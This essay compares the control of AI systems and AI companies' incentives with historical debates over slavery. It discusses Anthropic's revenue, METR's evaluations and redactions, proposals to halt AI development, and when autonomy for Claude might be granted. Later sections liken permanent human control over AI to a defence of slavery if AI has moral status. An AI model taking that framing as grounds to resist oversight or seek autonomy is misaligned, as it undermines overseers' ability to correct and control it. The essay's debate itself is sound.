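Under slavery, the people who lost their freedom for the sake of white safety also did the work that made their owners rich. AI companies sell labour too, and Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Some safety measures help to earn that money, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't do things they didn't ask for. Training models to be controllable therefore both protects the public and improves the product, so it is weak evidence of a company's motives. Shelving a model is stronger evidence, because the company gives up the revenue the model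 could have earned.

Critics also suspect companies of asking for regulation that would hold back their competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's policy work as part of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Both claims could be true, since a rich company can make real sacrifices and still find strict rules easier to meet than a small company would.

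Amodei's plan for making AI safe is also commercially convenient, because it gives Anthropic a reason to win the market. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, and he says this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Many safety advocates ask for measures that nobody can sell as a product. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building superintelligence or the general-purpose systems that would lead to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios'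 *First look* (2026).

These proposals give up the profit along with the danger, because no company can sell the work of a system that nobody has built. The closest equivalent among slaveholders would have been planters who stopped buying captives because they feared a revolt. Even the Virginians who supported a ban on importing captives may have wanted to raise the price of the people they already held.

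Safety advocates also have interests of their own, since some have jobs, donors and reputations that depend on other people taking the danger seriously. A halt to AI development would also harm people who had no say in it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would speed up such cures, some patients would die because of the delay.

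Protecting humans might also harm the AI systems themselves, if they can suffer. Most of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected companies to lead in creating digital minds and the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare such minds could have. If they are right, the companies that profit from these systems would make most of the early decisions about them, and few voters would object. Not building the systems would avoid this problem.

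### Can outsiders check the evidence?

Slaveholders supplied most of the evidence that the people they enslaved were content, and could punish those people for saying otherwise. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their models, but Anthropic has let outsiders see a good deal of it.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR was uncertain about its estimate that progress had doubled in speed, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

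The public can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, because faster progress is the danger Amodei warns about, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same thing.

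Anthropic let METR say that there were redactions and whether they affected the findings. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing that any is missing. One remedy would be to show the evidence to people who would not use it to build AI. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the evidence.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's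 early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published on 5 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review influenced this disclosure, though the company may have been about to make it anyway.

Since October, six METR employees have had desks and internal access at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

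Safety advocates usually have fewer secrets. The AI Futures Project published its forecasting model, so Gould and Bostock could use it. But their results don't independently confirm the project's, since any mistake in the model would affect both.

### When would control loosen?

Canning said that enslaved people should be free once they were ready, but set no standard that a whole population could meet. Anthropic's plans for Claude have a similar gap. *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and that people should be extremely cautious about giving AI systems power they could not take back. It sets no date or measure of trust, and Anthropic will judge when Claude has earned more autonomy.

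A company has good reason not to publish a pass mark for autonomy, because a model might learn to reach it without becoming trustworthy. Alexander and Simon propose regular review for suspended systems, and a similar rule for autonomy would be better than a pass mark. It would make a company defend each restriction at set times, even if nobody could say in advance what would justify lifting it.

AI leaders disagree about whether people should ever give up control. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic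 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

If humans are to stay in charge permanently, however trustworthy AI systems become, no evidence could justify loosening control. That would be acceptable if the systems cannot be wronged, because nobody would then owe them freedom. People may also want to govern themselves even if an AI could do it safely. But if AI systems have moral status, a commitment to permanent control would resemble Dew's defence of permanent slavery more than Canning's plan to end it.

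Advocates of halting AI development state only vague conditions for resuming it. Scher and colleagues would continue a halt until development can proceed without the risks of catastrophe. Lifland wants nobody to build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to do so safely. The colonizationists' condition for emancipation was never met. To avoid the same result, advocates of a halt would need to say what evidence of safety they would accept.

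Amodei states a condition for tightening control. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

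### Self-interested people can be right

People with a motive to exaggerate a danger may still be right about it, so judging a forecast only by the forecaster's interests can mislead. Charles Ellis, a Jamaican planter who sat in the House of Commons, had strong reasons to resist reform in 1823, but he was largely right that promising reform and then obstructing it could lead to revolt. Tocqueville had no stake in American slavery, but the war of extermination he expected never came.

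When people do badly on these questions, it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. Drug companies profit from the drugs they test, and regulators require trials and inspect the data instead of trusting the companies' claims or assuming that the drugs don't work. AI companies have given outsiders more reason to believe them than slaveholders did, by accepting some delays and letting critical evaluators in. But there is much less reason to trust them to decide alone how fast to build AI or when to loosen control over it, because they profit from both decisions and have set no clear standard for either.

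Some of the best evidence for AI companies' warnings comes from people who don't sell AI. The UK AI Security Institute ran the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and published the results. Even if Anthropic exaggerates the danger to impress customers or legislators, that wouldn't explain what the institute found.
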